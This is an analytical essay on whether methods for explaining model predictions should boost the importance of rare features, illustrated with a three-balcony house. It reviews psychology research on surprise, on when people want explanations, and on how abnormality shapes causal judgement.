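# Abnormality and surprise in explanations of model predictions

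## The house with three balconies and the claim it illustrates

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to predict an outcome in new ones, such as the price of a house from its size and location. Many models are too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built separate methods that explain single predictions. When people explain things to one another, they tend to name an unusual cause. Some authors conclude that explanation methods should do something similar and give a feature more importance if it is rare or unprecedented. They illustrate this with a house.

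The model predicts that this house will be very expensive. The house is larger than average, in an excellent location and recently renovated, and it has three balconies, which no other house in the data has. According to an explanation method, all four facts raised the predicted price by the same amount. Someone asked why the house is so expensive may still answer "because it has three balconies". The balconies are unusual, while large, well-located, renovated houses are familiar, and most people already know that they cost more.

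A *feature* is one input to a model, such as floor area or number of balconies, and its *value* is what a given house has. An *attribution* is the amount by which one feature value moved the prediction away from a reference prediction, often the average over many houses. Honegger's (2018) master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives a worked example. The average house costs 500,000, and the model predicts 600,000 for the house in question. Its size of 350 square metres, against an average of 300, added 40,000. Its location added 80,000, and its below-average condition subtracted 20,000. The three attributions sum to 100,000, the difference between the prediction and the average.

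The balcony example comes without figures, so suppose the reference prediction is 500,000 and the prediction is 900,000, with attributions of 100,000 each for size, location, renovation and balconies.

The owner may have a different comparison in mind. Philosophers use the word *foil* for the outcome that a person expected and did not get. An owner who knows that her house is big, well placed and newly renovated might have expected 800,000, and she wants to know why the model predicts 900,000 instead. If the balconies add 100,000 to a house like hers, they are the right answer, because her estimate already covered the other three advantages. Their rarity then matters only to the extent that it led her to leave them out. The four attributions are still equal, but she is comparing her house with the one she thought she had instead of the average house.

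### From a survey of psychology to advice for software

Both known versions of the example go back to a survey of the social sciences. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, because he thought most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that people rarely expect a full list of causes. They pick one or two, and unusual conditions are likely to be among them. He illustrates this with the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "because of faulty seals" is the better explanation, since every shuttle launches into oxygen and most have sound seals.

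Miller distinguishes *causal attribution*, working out what contributed to an event, from explanation, which also involves *causal selection* (choosing the one or two causes to mention) and communicating those causes to somebody. In his view, showing a user the whole causal chain is only attribution. Experiments on causal selection found that people favour unusual causes, as well as intentional and recent ones.

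Christoph Molnar turned the survey into advice for practitioners in *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter in an earlier edition of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He recommends giving only one to three reasons for a prediction, even when there are more. If a feature is abnormal, for example because it has a rare category, and it influenced the prediction, he recommends including it even when ordinary features had just as much influence. In his example, a house's two balconies "might be the best explanation" for its price, even if some method attributes just as much of the price to each of its size, neighbourhood and renovation.

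Molnar supports the advice with an exam example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Students pass a course by giving a presentation, unless the teacher decides to ask extra questions. One student has not studied and has a 10% chance of answering them. The teacher asks him the questions and he fails. If the teacher asks such questions 95 times in 100, Molnar would say that the student failed because he did not study. If the teacher asks them 2 times in 100, Molnar would say that the student failed because the teacher tested him. Only the frequency of testing differs between the two versions. The example suggests that frequency can change which cause sounds right, but the only evidence in the passage is Molnar's own judgement.

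The exam case also mixes two senses of "abnormal". Something is *statistically* abnormal if it is improbable in some reference population, as extra questions are with the lenient teacher. It is *prescriptively* abnormal if it breaks a rule or fails to function as it should. Not studying is prescriptively abnormal no matter how many students do it, and Molnar speaks of the student's "fault". Miller covers both senses. He reports research in which people regard a bee without a stinger as abnormal because bees are supposed to have stingers, and other research in which people blame an outcome on inappropriate behaviour. The Challenger's seals were both unusual and broken, so that example cannot show which kind of abnormality matters to the explanation.

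Three balconies are abnormal only in the statistical sense, since they break no rule and are not defective. Evidence that people cite broken parts and broken rules therefore supports the balcony claim less than it might seem to. The most relevant findings are those in which a cause was merely infrequent.

### Including a feature and enlarging its number

Honegger takes the example from Molnar, but his house has one more balcony. He cites a 2018 version of a book that Molnar kept revising online, so the extra balcony may not be Honegger's addition. His example also has a different description of the data and a different request.

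In Molnar's version, the balcony count is a *rare value*, one that seldom occurs in the training data. The data include a few such houses, so the model has had some chance to learn what they sell for. Honegger describes three balconies as a trait unseen in all the other houses. If the house is a new one that the model has to price, three is an *unseen value*, one that never occurs in the training data. The model still produces a price, but any amount it adds for the third balcony is extrapolated from houses with fewer balconies.

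Molnar and Honegger also ask for different things. Molnar wants the abnormal feature included in the explanation. If a website has room for three reasons and four features are tied at 100,000 each, his advice guarantees the balconies a place but leaves their number at 100,000. Honegger wants explanation methods to "attribute higher importance" to unusual features if these have a significant effect on the prediction. Honegger defines an explanation as the list of importance values for all the features of a case. On that definition, attributing higher importance to the balconies means giving them a larger number, not just showing them first.

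Increasing one feature's attribution means reducing others if the total is to stay the same. In Honegger's worked case, the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which is 400,000 with the figures above. If the balconies' attribution rises to 160,000, the other three features have to share 240,000 and fall to 80,000 each. The user then reads that the balconies contributed twice as much as the renovation, although the method found that they contributed equally. The explanation is no longer *faithful*, meaning that it no longer correctly reports what the model computes. If the balconies' attribution rises and the others stay as they were, the average and the attributions no longer add up to the predicted price.

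The two requests also apply under different conditions. Molnar's applies whenever the abnormal feature influenced the prediction at all, while Honegger's applies only when the influence is significant. He sets no threshold for significance. Honegger asks for much more than Molnar, so he needs the more cautious condition.

### What Honegger's axioms test

In his thesis, Honegger set out to find criteria for comparing explanation methods. He proposes three axioms, which he says he based on the properties of good explanations he had described, including a focus on abnormality.

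- *Identity*: identical cases must get identical explanations.
- *Separability*: different cases must get different explanations.
- *Stability*: similar cases must get similar explanations. For house prices, Honegger takes each house in turn and checks that the other houses' distances from it correlate positively, in rank order, with the distances between the explanations.

None of the axioms takes into account how often a value occurs in the data. A method that assigns 100,000 to each of the four features and a method that assigns 160,000 to the balconies can both give the same explanation when run twice on the same house, different explanations for different houses, and broadly similar explanations for similar houses. So satisfying the axioms does not show whether a method meets Honegger's demand or ignores it. If anything, stability conflicts slightly with the demand, because a house with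 three balconies closely resembles the same house with two, and a large bonus for the unseen value would make their explanations less similar.

The bonus that Honegger recommends conflicts more sharply with another part of the thesis, which lists symmetry among the desirable properties of *Shapley values*. These are attributions that average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Symmetry requires two features to have equal attributions if they always add the same amount, whichever other features have already been revealed. If the balconies and the renovation are such a pair, symmetry rules out the bonus.

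Honegger's experiments give useful results about consistency, but they do not settle the matter because their data have no balcony feature. He trained a model on more than 21,000 house sales in King County, the area around Seattle, and applied the axioms to two explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's predictions for randomly altered cases, and SHAP is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. On 5,355 test houses, SHAP always satisfied identity, while LIME never did because its random sampling gives a new answer each time. SHAP also violated separability less often, in 28 of about 28.7 million comparisons against 134 for LIME, and its average rank correlation for stability was 0.70 against LIME's 0.49.

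Honegger's data do include a house with 33 bedrooms. The average is 3.4 and the standard deviation 0.93, so this house is about 32 standard deviations above the mean. It would have been a good test of how the two methods treat an extreme value, but Honegger mentions it only as a curiosity. His results are counts and correlations over thousands of houses, so a single unusual house barely affects them. The requirement that abnormal values receive higher importance therefore rests on Miller's survey and Molnar's reading of it, without a direct test.

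### When every cause has to be listed

Molnar limits his advice to explanations for lay people and people with little time. Someone who has a legal duty to list every feature that influenced a prediction, or who is debugging a model, needs a complete causal attribution and should ignore the advice. Honegger repeats the point about legal duty.

Debugging is rightly an exception, because faults often involve ordinary values. In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of the book's third edition, Molnar recalls a model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Snow is not unusual in a photograph of a wolf, so a developer who saw only the rare features of each picture could miss the fault. So could a developer whose software had lowered the figure for snow in favor of something rarer.

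Molnar's version of the advice is easy to combine with his exception. The software computes the attributions once, the developer reads all of them, and the house owner gets a selection of two or three. Under Honegger's version the numbers themselves change, and the developer would need a second, unadjusted set. (The contents of the 2025 edition, Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, no longer include a chapter on human-friendly explanations. Molnar says that he made the introductory part leaner, which is no sign that he has changed his mind.)

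### Four questions in one example

The balcony example feels persuasive partly because it combines four separate questions: when people want an explanation, which cause they cite, what importance value a feature should get, and what the user learns. Honegger covers all four in one paragraph. He starts with outcomes that violate expectations, says that explaining them lets people learn, introduces the house, and ends with the importance values.

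The initial surprise is about the price, while the rarity is about the balconies, and either can occur without the other. Hardly anyone would ask about the three-balcony house if the model gave it an ordinary price, and a startling price can come from a house whose features are all common. The way people choose causes also doesn't determine how attributions are calculated. Miller's evidence is about what people say once they know the causes, whereas an attribution depends on the model and the reference houses. Rarity may already affect the attribution through those reference houses, since a rare value differs from nearly all of theirs, so adding a bonus for rarity could count it twice.

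Whether the owner learns something true from the explanation is a separate question. In *Importance of Interpretability*, another chapter from an earlier edition, Molnar describes people as having a *mental model*, a set of beliefs about how things relate, which they update by explaining what they did not expect. For example, a man works out that he feels sick whenever he eats certain red berries, and stops eating them. An owner who hears "because it has three balconies" might correctly learn that the model adds 100,000 for them. She might also conclude that balconies matter more than floor area, which is false of this model. Molnar also asks that an explanation hold beyond the single case, so that if a second balcony raises the price of one house, for example, it should do so for similar houses too. This can be checked against at least a few sales when a value is rare, but there are no sales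 to check it against for the third balcony.

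## Why unexpected predictions make people ask for explanations

The homeowner who expected 800,000 and sees 900,000 will probably ask why the house is so expensive. Her question leaves out the foil, the 800,000 she had in mind. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, argue that when non-experts ask about a single output of a system they generally trust, they usually ask out of surprise and mean "why not what I expected?" In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner, who expected the cake to be in the fridge, asks why. "The cake has to stay cool" is true but doesn't help her, because she already knows that. She doesn't know that the cake is too big for the fridge. Similarly, "because it is large and well located" wouldn't help the homeowner, who already knows that about her house.

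Spillner and colleagues support this with examples and with a survey by Liao and colleagues, who questioned practitioners, not users. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed users directly. They showed 32 lay people around Vancouver cards with different kinds of explanation, and one of the four tasks was to price a house for sale with an AI estimate. When the AI's prediction differed from their own, most participants wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of the key features. One hoped to find that the AI was "checking things that I've never thought about". When the predictions matched, participants were less interested in explanations, and one would not "waste my time" on them.

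Surprise did not always lead participants to ask for an explanation. Some who were confident in their own judgement lost trust in the AI and did not investigate further, and others wanted a second opinion from a human expert.

### Two ways to measure surprise

*Surprisal* measures how improbable an outcome was for the person who saw it. It is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the owner divides possible prices into bands 50,000 wide and gives the band around 900,000 a probability of 1/32. Its surprisal is −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits, the same as for five heads in a row from a fair coin. Linguists often use surprisal because people take longer to read improbable words (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016, *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*).

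*Bayesian surprise*, which Itti and Baldi introduced, measures how far an outcome moves a person's beliefs. It compares the probability of each hypothesis *h* before and after the observation:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(*h* | price) × log₂ [ P(*h* | price) / P(*h*) ]

Suppose the owner gives a probability of 15/16 to the hypothesis that the model ignores balconies and 1/16 to the hypothesis that it adds value for them. She is certain that a model that ignores balconies would never price her house at 900,000, and she thinks that one that adds value for them would do so half the time. The probability of seeing 900,000 is therefore 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32. Seeing it raises her probability that the model adds value for balconies from 1/16 to 1, so the Bayesian surprise is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

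A second owner starts with the same beliefs, but she knows that the website is broken and shows one of 32 price bands at random each time she reloads it. For her too, 900,000 has a probability of 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits. She dismisses it as noise because it is equally likely whether or not the model raises its price for a balcony. Her beliefs don't change, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

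A third owner is less certain than the first. She thinks a model that ignores balconies would still predict 900,000 one time in 60, and one that adds value for them would do so one time in four. The total probability of this prediction is again 1/32, but she is left undecided between the two hypotheses.

| Owner | Surprisal | Belief that the model pays for balconies | Bayesian surprise | Remainder |
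|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain what 900,000 means | 5 bits | 1/16 → 1 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Undecided afterwards | 5 bits | 1/16 → 1/2 | 1.05 bits | 3.95 bits |
| Knows the website is broken | 5 bits | 1/16 → 1/16 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives the identity used in the last column, which is that surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus remaining uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is the price's surprisal under each hypothesis, averaged with weights from the owner's new beliefs.

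Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with a television that suddenly shows static. The first burst changes the viewer's beliefs a great deal, because it means something is wrong with the set. After that, each frame's pixels are as hard to predict as the last frame's, but the viewer learns nothing from them. Likewise, the broken website's owner changed her beliefs when she first saw the price jump around, and only later prices score zero.

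Surprisal also depends on how finely the owner divides the prices. If she splits each band in half and divides its probability evenly, the surprisal rises from 5 bits to 6, while the Bayesian surprise stays the same. Someone with no idea what houses cost could spread her expectations evenly over 32 bands, and then every price would have a surprisal of 5 bits. The number of houses with three balconies affects both measures only through the owner's expectations about the price.

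The evidence is mixed on whether surprisal or Bayesian surprise better matches human reactions. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, an approximation of surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability well, and Bayesian surprise did much worse. However, *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* reports that children's pupils responded in line with Bayesian surprise, the size of the belief change, after the children had made an explicit prediction. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, the two measures may correspond to different brain signals. Ratings, pupil responses and brain signals are only indirect evidence about when people ask for explanations.

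The table suggests that neither measure alone would predict such requests well. Surprisal is the same for all three owners, although the one with the broken website has little reason to ask about this particular price. Bayesian surprise is highest for the owner who has already worked out what happened. The undecided owner probably has the most reason to ask, but her Bayesian surprise is between that of the other two.

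### Surprise as difficulty in explaining

Another account of surprise fits the undecided owner better. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, propose that the harder an outcome is to explain, the more surprising it is. Someone who comes home to find their walls a different colour will be very surprised if they can think of no reason for it, less surprised if their friends have been smirking for weeks (it could be a prank), and hardly surprised if they left decorators in the house that morning. On this view, surprise reflects how much mental work it takes to fit the outcome to everything else you know.

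Foster and Keane tested the idea in two experiments with students, who read nine short stories and rated how surprising each ending was from 1 to 7. Each story had two possible endings. In one story, Rebecca dries herself after a swim and notices that her skin has turned red or turquoise, depending on the version. Readers have a ready-made explanation for red skin but not for turquoise skin. Before giving a rating, half of the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, and the other half answered two easy questions about the story.

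The first experiment had 40 participants, one of whom Foster and Keane excluded. Endings with familiar explanations had an average rating of 3.92, against 5.73 for the others. Students who had written an explanation gave an average rating of 4.40, against 5.27 for those who had answered the easy questions. In the second experiment, with 56 students after exclusions, endings with familiar explanations again got lower ratings (4.51 against 6.21), and students who had written an explanation again gave lower ratings (5.09 against 5.56).

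The large difference between the endings could reflect either probability or ease of explanation, because turquoise skin is both less likely than red skin and harder to explain. Foster and Keane acknowledge that a theory based on probability makes the same prediction. The difference between the tasks is better evidence for their account. Both groups read the same stories, so the endings were equally improbable, but the students who had to explain them were less surprised. But that effect was only about half a point in the second experiment, and answering easy questions may differ from explaining in other ways.

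The second experiment also varied whether the circumstances were unusual. Lorna asks for a knife in a restaurant, and the waiter either says that they have none or brings her a banana. Some students read that she was in her favourite restaurant, some that she had never been there before, and some read neither. These details made no difference to the students' average surprise. An unusual circumstance need not change how surprising an outcome is, at least when the circumstance does little to explain the outcome.

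If Foster and Keane are right, an owner who sees 900,000 and immediately thinks of her balconies as the reason will be less surprised than one who can think of nothing, even if both gave that price the same probability. The first owner may not ask for an explanation, even if her guess is wrong. The experiments don't show this, because they measured surprise and gave nobody the chance to ask for an explanation.

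### What studies of requests have found

Researchers linked unexpected outputs to requests for explanations before the current methods for explaining machine learning existed. In 1999, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed studies of knowledge-based systems, which are programs that reason from stored expertise. They concluded that explanations matter to users who perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or lack knowledge they need to solve a problem. Ten years later, Lim and Dey collected the questions that people ask about software that adapts to its surroundings. Jin and colleagues credit them with a list of question types that separates "why not" from "why".

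Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, compared expected with unexpected behaviour by showing people scenarios with an automated text classifier. When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. The rest preferred to know which input features had led to the output, which is roughly what an attribution provides. When the output was unexpected, participants agreed less about what they wanted, and those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an account of the system's internal workings. This gives some reason to doubt that surprised users want a list of features, although many of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed did ask for one.

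*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) showed 186 people 16 videos that ranged from successful interactions to robot errors. According to a later robot study, it found that people expect explanations after errors or unexpected behaviour, but not after routine success. But errors and surprises may prompt different questions. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), unexpected behaviour made participants want to understand the robot's thinking, whereas failure made them want to fix it.

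The later robot study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), directly measured the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. It recruited 33 volunteers from academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about household tasks in which the robot did something odd. In one, the robot is asked to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups. For at least three of six such scenarios, each participant rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself.

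Across 120 answers, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so the probability itself doesn't triple. If the ratings went into the analysis as the numbers 1 to 5, the published coefficients imply that about 42% of people who are not at all surprised (a rating of 1) still want an explanation, rising to about 71% at a rating of 2, 89% at 3 and 99% at 5. Most of the increase is between ratings of 1 and 3.

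The pseudo R-squared was about 0.21. This statistic usually compares the fit of a model that uses surprise with the fit of one that ignores it, and it is not the share of variance that surprise explains. A value of 0.21 is a real improvement, but people could still have had many other reasons to say yes. The interval is probably too narrow, because each person gave between three and four answers on average and Wang and colleagues report no adjustment for that. They also designed all the scenarios to be surprising, so the study has no ordinary robot behaviour for comparison. They did not vary surprise independently of everything else, so a scenario that looked like a mistake could have raised both the surprise rating and the wish for an explanation.

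Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. The highest-rated kind, at 4.38 out of 5, gave the circumstances relevant to the robot's decision. A bare description of the action scored 1.53 and a general goal 1.59, while long lists of the robot's beliefs or intentions scored in between. In the dishwasher example, the relevant circumstance is that the door is closed, which is normal for a dishwasher but explains the action the user did not expect.

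Wang and colleagues used these results to build a simple surprise detector. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and then adds it, so that it doesn't explain the same sequence twice. A house-price website could similarly ask owners for their own estimate first and offer an explanation if the prediction is far from it.

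### Signs that a user needs an explanation

Asking people whether they want an explanation tends to exaggerate the demand. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt et al., 2025) describes a "why-not mentality", in which users accept any explanation on offer because it seems to have no downside. That may be why so many unsurprised people said yes in the robot study. Open questions tend to understate the demand, since users have to imagine what they might have wanted.

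Deters and colleagues therefore looked for signs that software could detect while somebody is using it. They asked 66 people about software they had recently used, when they had needed an explanation, and what they did and felt at the time. They catalogued 17 signs in users' behaviour, 8 system events, and 14 emotions or physical reactions. Participants most often described interruptions to their work, especially going back and forth between screens or cancelling an action. The most common system events were anomalies, such as a navigation app suggesting a different route from the usual one. Some people who didn't understand a system's behaviour repeated the same action, apparently to work it out by trial and error. An owner who keeps re-entering her house's details with a different number of balconies may also be using trial and error to understand the prediction.

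The catalogue relies on what people remembered, and nobody has yet tested how reliably the signs identify a need. Still, it shows that much of the demand for explanations has nothing to do with surprising outputs. Of the 163 needs that participants reported, 99 were about how to use the software and only 35 were about how the system behaved. The feelings reported were mostly unpleasant, with 47 mentions of annoyance and 15 of curiosity.

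### Other reasons to ask, and whether the answer helps

People also ask about predictions they fully expected, and software that explained only surprising predictions wouldn't meet their needs. Molnar exempts debugging and legal duties from his advice. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) also list learning from a system as a use for explanations, and they want explanations to help people contest decisions. In the interviews by Jin and colleagues, one participant wanted reasons for a house price she already agreed with, in case a buyer said she was charging too much.

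Wanting an explanation also doesn't mean that it will help. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so an applicant with good grades might have a long negative bar for grades. Hunsicker and colleagues expected these bars to help people notice the error.

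The inaccurate scores did violate expectations more than the accurate ones, which partly explained why people departed further from them. But participants who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who saw none, and also felt they understood the algorithm better. In the house example, the owner may likewise be surprised by a price that is wrong. If she reads that the balconies added 100,000 and finds that reasonable, she may stop doubting a prediction she was right to doubt.

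## Why people name the unusual cause

An owner who asks why the model prices her house at 900,000 will probably hear one or two reasons, even from someone who knows all four. In an early study of how people pick out one factor among many, Kahneman and Tversky (1981, *The Simulation Heuristic*) had students read about Mr Jones, a banker who dies on his way home from work. He brakes hard at an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When he sets off again, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The students then completed a sentence that his family might have begun with "If only...".

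In the *route* version, Mr Jones left the office at his regular time but drove home along the shore, which he did not normally do, to enjoy the view. In the *time* version, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores for his wife. The students' first answers changed the following parts of the story.

| Part changed | Route version | Time version |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
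| The time he left | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The teenager's presence | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

(The percentages are shares of the answers in each column. The columns add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the 62 and 61 students in the two groups.)

Students were much more likely to change the route if it was unusual, and the same was true of the departure time. Neither the shore road nor the early departure broke a rule, so this result resembles the balcony example more than the Challenger's faulty seals do.

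However, the students did not simply undo the least probable event. That was the two vehicles reaching the same spot in the same few seconds, and no student wrote that Mr Jones should have arrived two or three seconds earlier. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people prefer "downhill" changes, which replace something exceptional with something normal. People rarely make "uphill" changes, which add an exception, and the students never swapped one arbitrary value for another. A rare value has to depart from some norm before people pick it out. A floor area of exactly 287 square metres may be as rare in the data as three balconies, but nobody would say that a house is expensive because it has 287 square metres rather than 286.

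Undoing an event is also different from naming its cause. Kahneman and Tversky thought the drugged driver was the natural cause of the accident, yet most students left him in the story. They suspected that people change whatever they are focusing on, so they wrote a version that said more about the driver, a teenager named Tom who had grabbed the keys after a quarrel with his father. Of the students who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives. Likewise, a seller and a buyer might pick out different features of the same house.

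### Abnormal compared with what?

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, applied abnormality to causes directly. Most theories at the time followed the psychologist Harold Kelley, who thought people look for a factor that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. For example, if only John laughs at a comedian, the cause is something about John. If John laughs at no other comedian, the cause is something about this comedian.

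In Hilton and Slugoski's *abnormal conditions focus model*, people use such facts to build a normal case for comparison. They then cite a condition that was necessary for the outcome and distinguishes the actual case from the normal one. A lit match and oxygen are both necessary for a forest fire, but a forest without a fire has oxygen too, so people cite the match. The model also accounts for general knowledge, since a fact that everyone would have assumed anyway is uninformative. In their first experiment, general knowledge affected how informative people found facts like those about John. In the second, these differences predicted which causes people chose.

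Which case counts as normal depends on the question. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, gives the example of the United States dropping the atomic bomb on Japan. If the question is why the United States did not rely on conventional weapons, the answer might be that an invasion would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. If the question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that Japan had no allies who could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

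All four features of the balcony house are abnormal compared with an average house, but only the balconies set it apart from other large, renovated houses in excellent locations. The model therefore singles out the balconies only if the owner has those houses in mind.

### A formula for the strength of a cause

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, developed a formula for how strongly people will judge that one event caused another. They imagine a person replaying the situation many times in her head. In some replays the cause is absent, and she checks whether it was *necessary*: would the outcome have failed to happen, with everything else as it was? In other replays the cause is present, and she checks whether it was *sufficient*: does the outcome happen even when the other circumstances vary? The cause's strength is the share of replays that pass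 the check:

Strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

The probabilities are how likely people are to imagine the cause as absent or present. Icard and colleagues assume that normal events come to mind more easily, where "normal" combines how often something happens with whether it follows a rule. If an event is rare but breaks no rule, its actual frequency is a reasonable estimate of the probability that people imagine it.

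Suppose a player draws a ball from each of two boxes. One in ten balls in the first box is green, and nine in ten balls in the second are blue. She draws a green ball and a blue ball, and she wins.

If the rules require both colours, each draw was necessary, so necessity is 1 for both. The green draw is sufficient whenever the other ball is blue, which happens with probability 0.9. The blue draw is sufficient only when the other ball is green, which happens with probability 0.1.

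- Green: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Blue: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If either colour is sufficient to win, neither draw was necessary, because the other would have won the game anyway.

- Green: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Blue: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

So people should credit the rare draw when the player needs both colours and the common draw when she needs only one. Molnar's failing student is like the player who needs both colours, because he fails only if he hasn't studied and the teacher also tests him.

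When both causes are required, a cause's score also depends on how normal the other cause is. In an earlier experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game if his coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed an unlikely total (more than 11) than when he needed a likely one (more than 2), although the coin was equally necessary in both games. The effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

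The formula also implies that rarity matters less when the other cause is common. If the other cause has a probability of 0.9, lowering a cause's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its score only from 0.91 to 0.99. If the other cause has a probability of 0.1, the same change raises the score from 0.19 to 0.91. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found robust evidence of this kind of interaction, with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning. Both kinds of norm are prescriptive, so the study does not show that rarity alone has the same effect.

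### Does the preference reverse?

Earlier research had mostly used cases in which the outcome required both causes. Icard and colleagues tested the predicted reversal in two online experiments, which had 426 and 370 participants after exclusions. Each participant read one short story in which two events led to an outcome, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a specified event had caused it. In one version of one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy are both in a room. In another version, it goes off when at least one of them is. Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. The first experiment used events that broke a rule, as in this story, and the second used events that were only improbable.

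| Kind of abnormality | Structure | Rating if abnormal | Rating if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | Both required | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rule | Either suffices | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Improbable event | Both required | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Improbable event | Either suffices | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The preference reversed in both experiments. This is hard to explain if people are only looking for someone to blame, because Billy's behaviour is just as bad when his presence alone is enough to set off the detector. Blame may still play some part, since the effect of breaking a rule was smaller in the one story where both events were required and the outcome was good.

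The second experiment is more relevant to balconies. When both events were required, being improbable raised the rating by 1.00 points, compared with 2.24 for breaking a rule. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different stories, but it suggests that evidence about broken rules overstates the effect of rarity. Icard and colleagues also describe a study in which one person broke a rule and the other did something rare. Administrators were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. When the pens ran out, people tended to say that the professor had caused the problem, although his behaviour was more common.

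These ratings show that the same event seems more or less of a cause depending on how normal it is. Each participant rated only one cause, so the ratings don't show which of two causes a person would mention.

### A rival model based on correlation

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) also proposes that people imagine alternative versions of what happened, but that they judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those versions. For the game with two boxes, this gives almost the same answers as the formula. If the imagined draws follow the actual proportions of balls, the correlations with winning are 0.94 for green and 0.10 for blue when the player needs both colours, and the two values swap when either colour is enough.

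Quillien and Lucas add that people imagine versions of events close to what actually happened. For each event, people keep the actual result with probability *s* and otherwise draw a new one at random. If *s* is 0.5, a player who drew a green ball from the first box imagines drawing green with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. An *s* of 0.73 best fitted the judgements of Quillien and Lucas's participants.

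Separating the two models requires games with more than two causes. In one such game, the player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary, and Icard's model predicts higher ratings for the common draws. But the 37 participants rated the rare draws higher, at an average of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.35 for the common ones, as the correlation model predicts.

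In another game, the player needed coloured balls from two of three urns, where the probabilities of drawing one were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. When she drew a coloured ball from all three, participants gave the 0.5 draw the highest rating (6.52, against 5.52 for the 0.05 draw and 5.12 for the 0.95 draw). In many imagined versions of the game, the 0.05 draw fails and the 0.95 draw succeeds, so the 0.5 draw decides the outcome. When the player missed the 0.95 draw and won with the other two, the 0.05 draw got the highest rating, at 7.65 against 6.36. The probabilities were the same in both cases, so the rarity of each draw cannot by itself explain the change in ratings.

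Quillien and Lucas's correlation model does not always fit people's judgements best. In a further experiment with 545 participants, the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with Icard's model and 0.80 with Quillien and Lucas's, although the two fitted the individual ratings about equally well. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a newer model, the Exogenous Sampler, which also specifies the mental steps behind the judgements. The new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them failed in some cases.

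### What this means for house prices

In the balcony example, no feature depends on another. Suppose a house with none of the four advantages costs 500,000 and each advantage adds 100,000. Whether the balconies were necessary then depends on what the owner asks.

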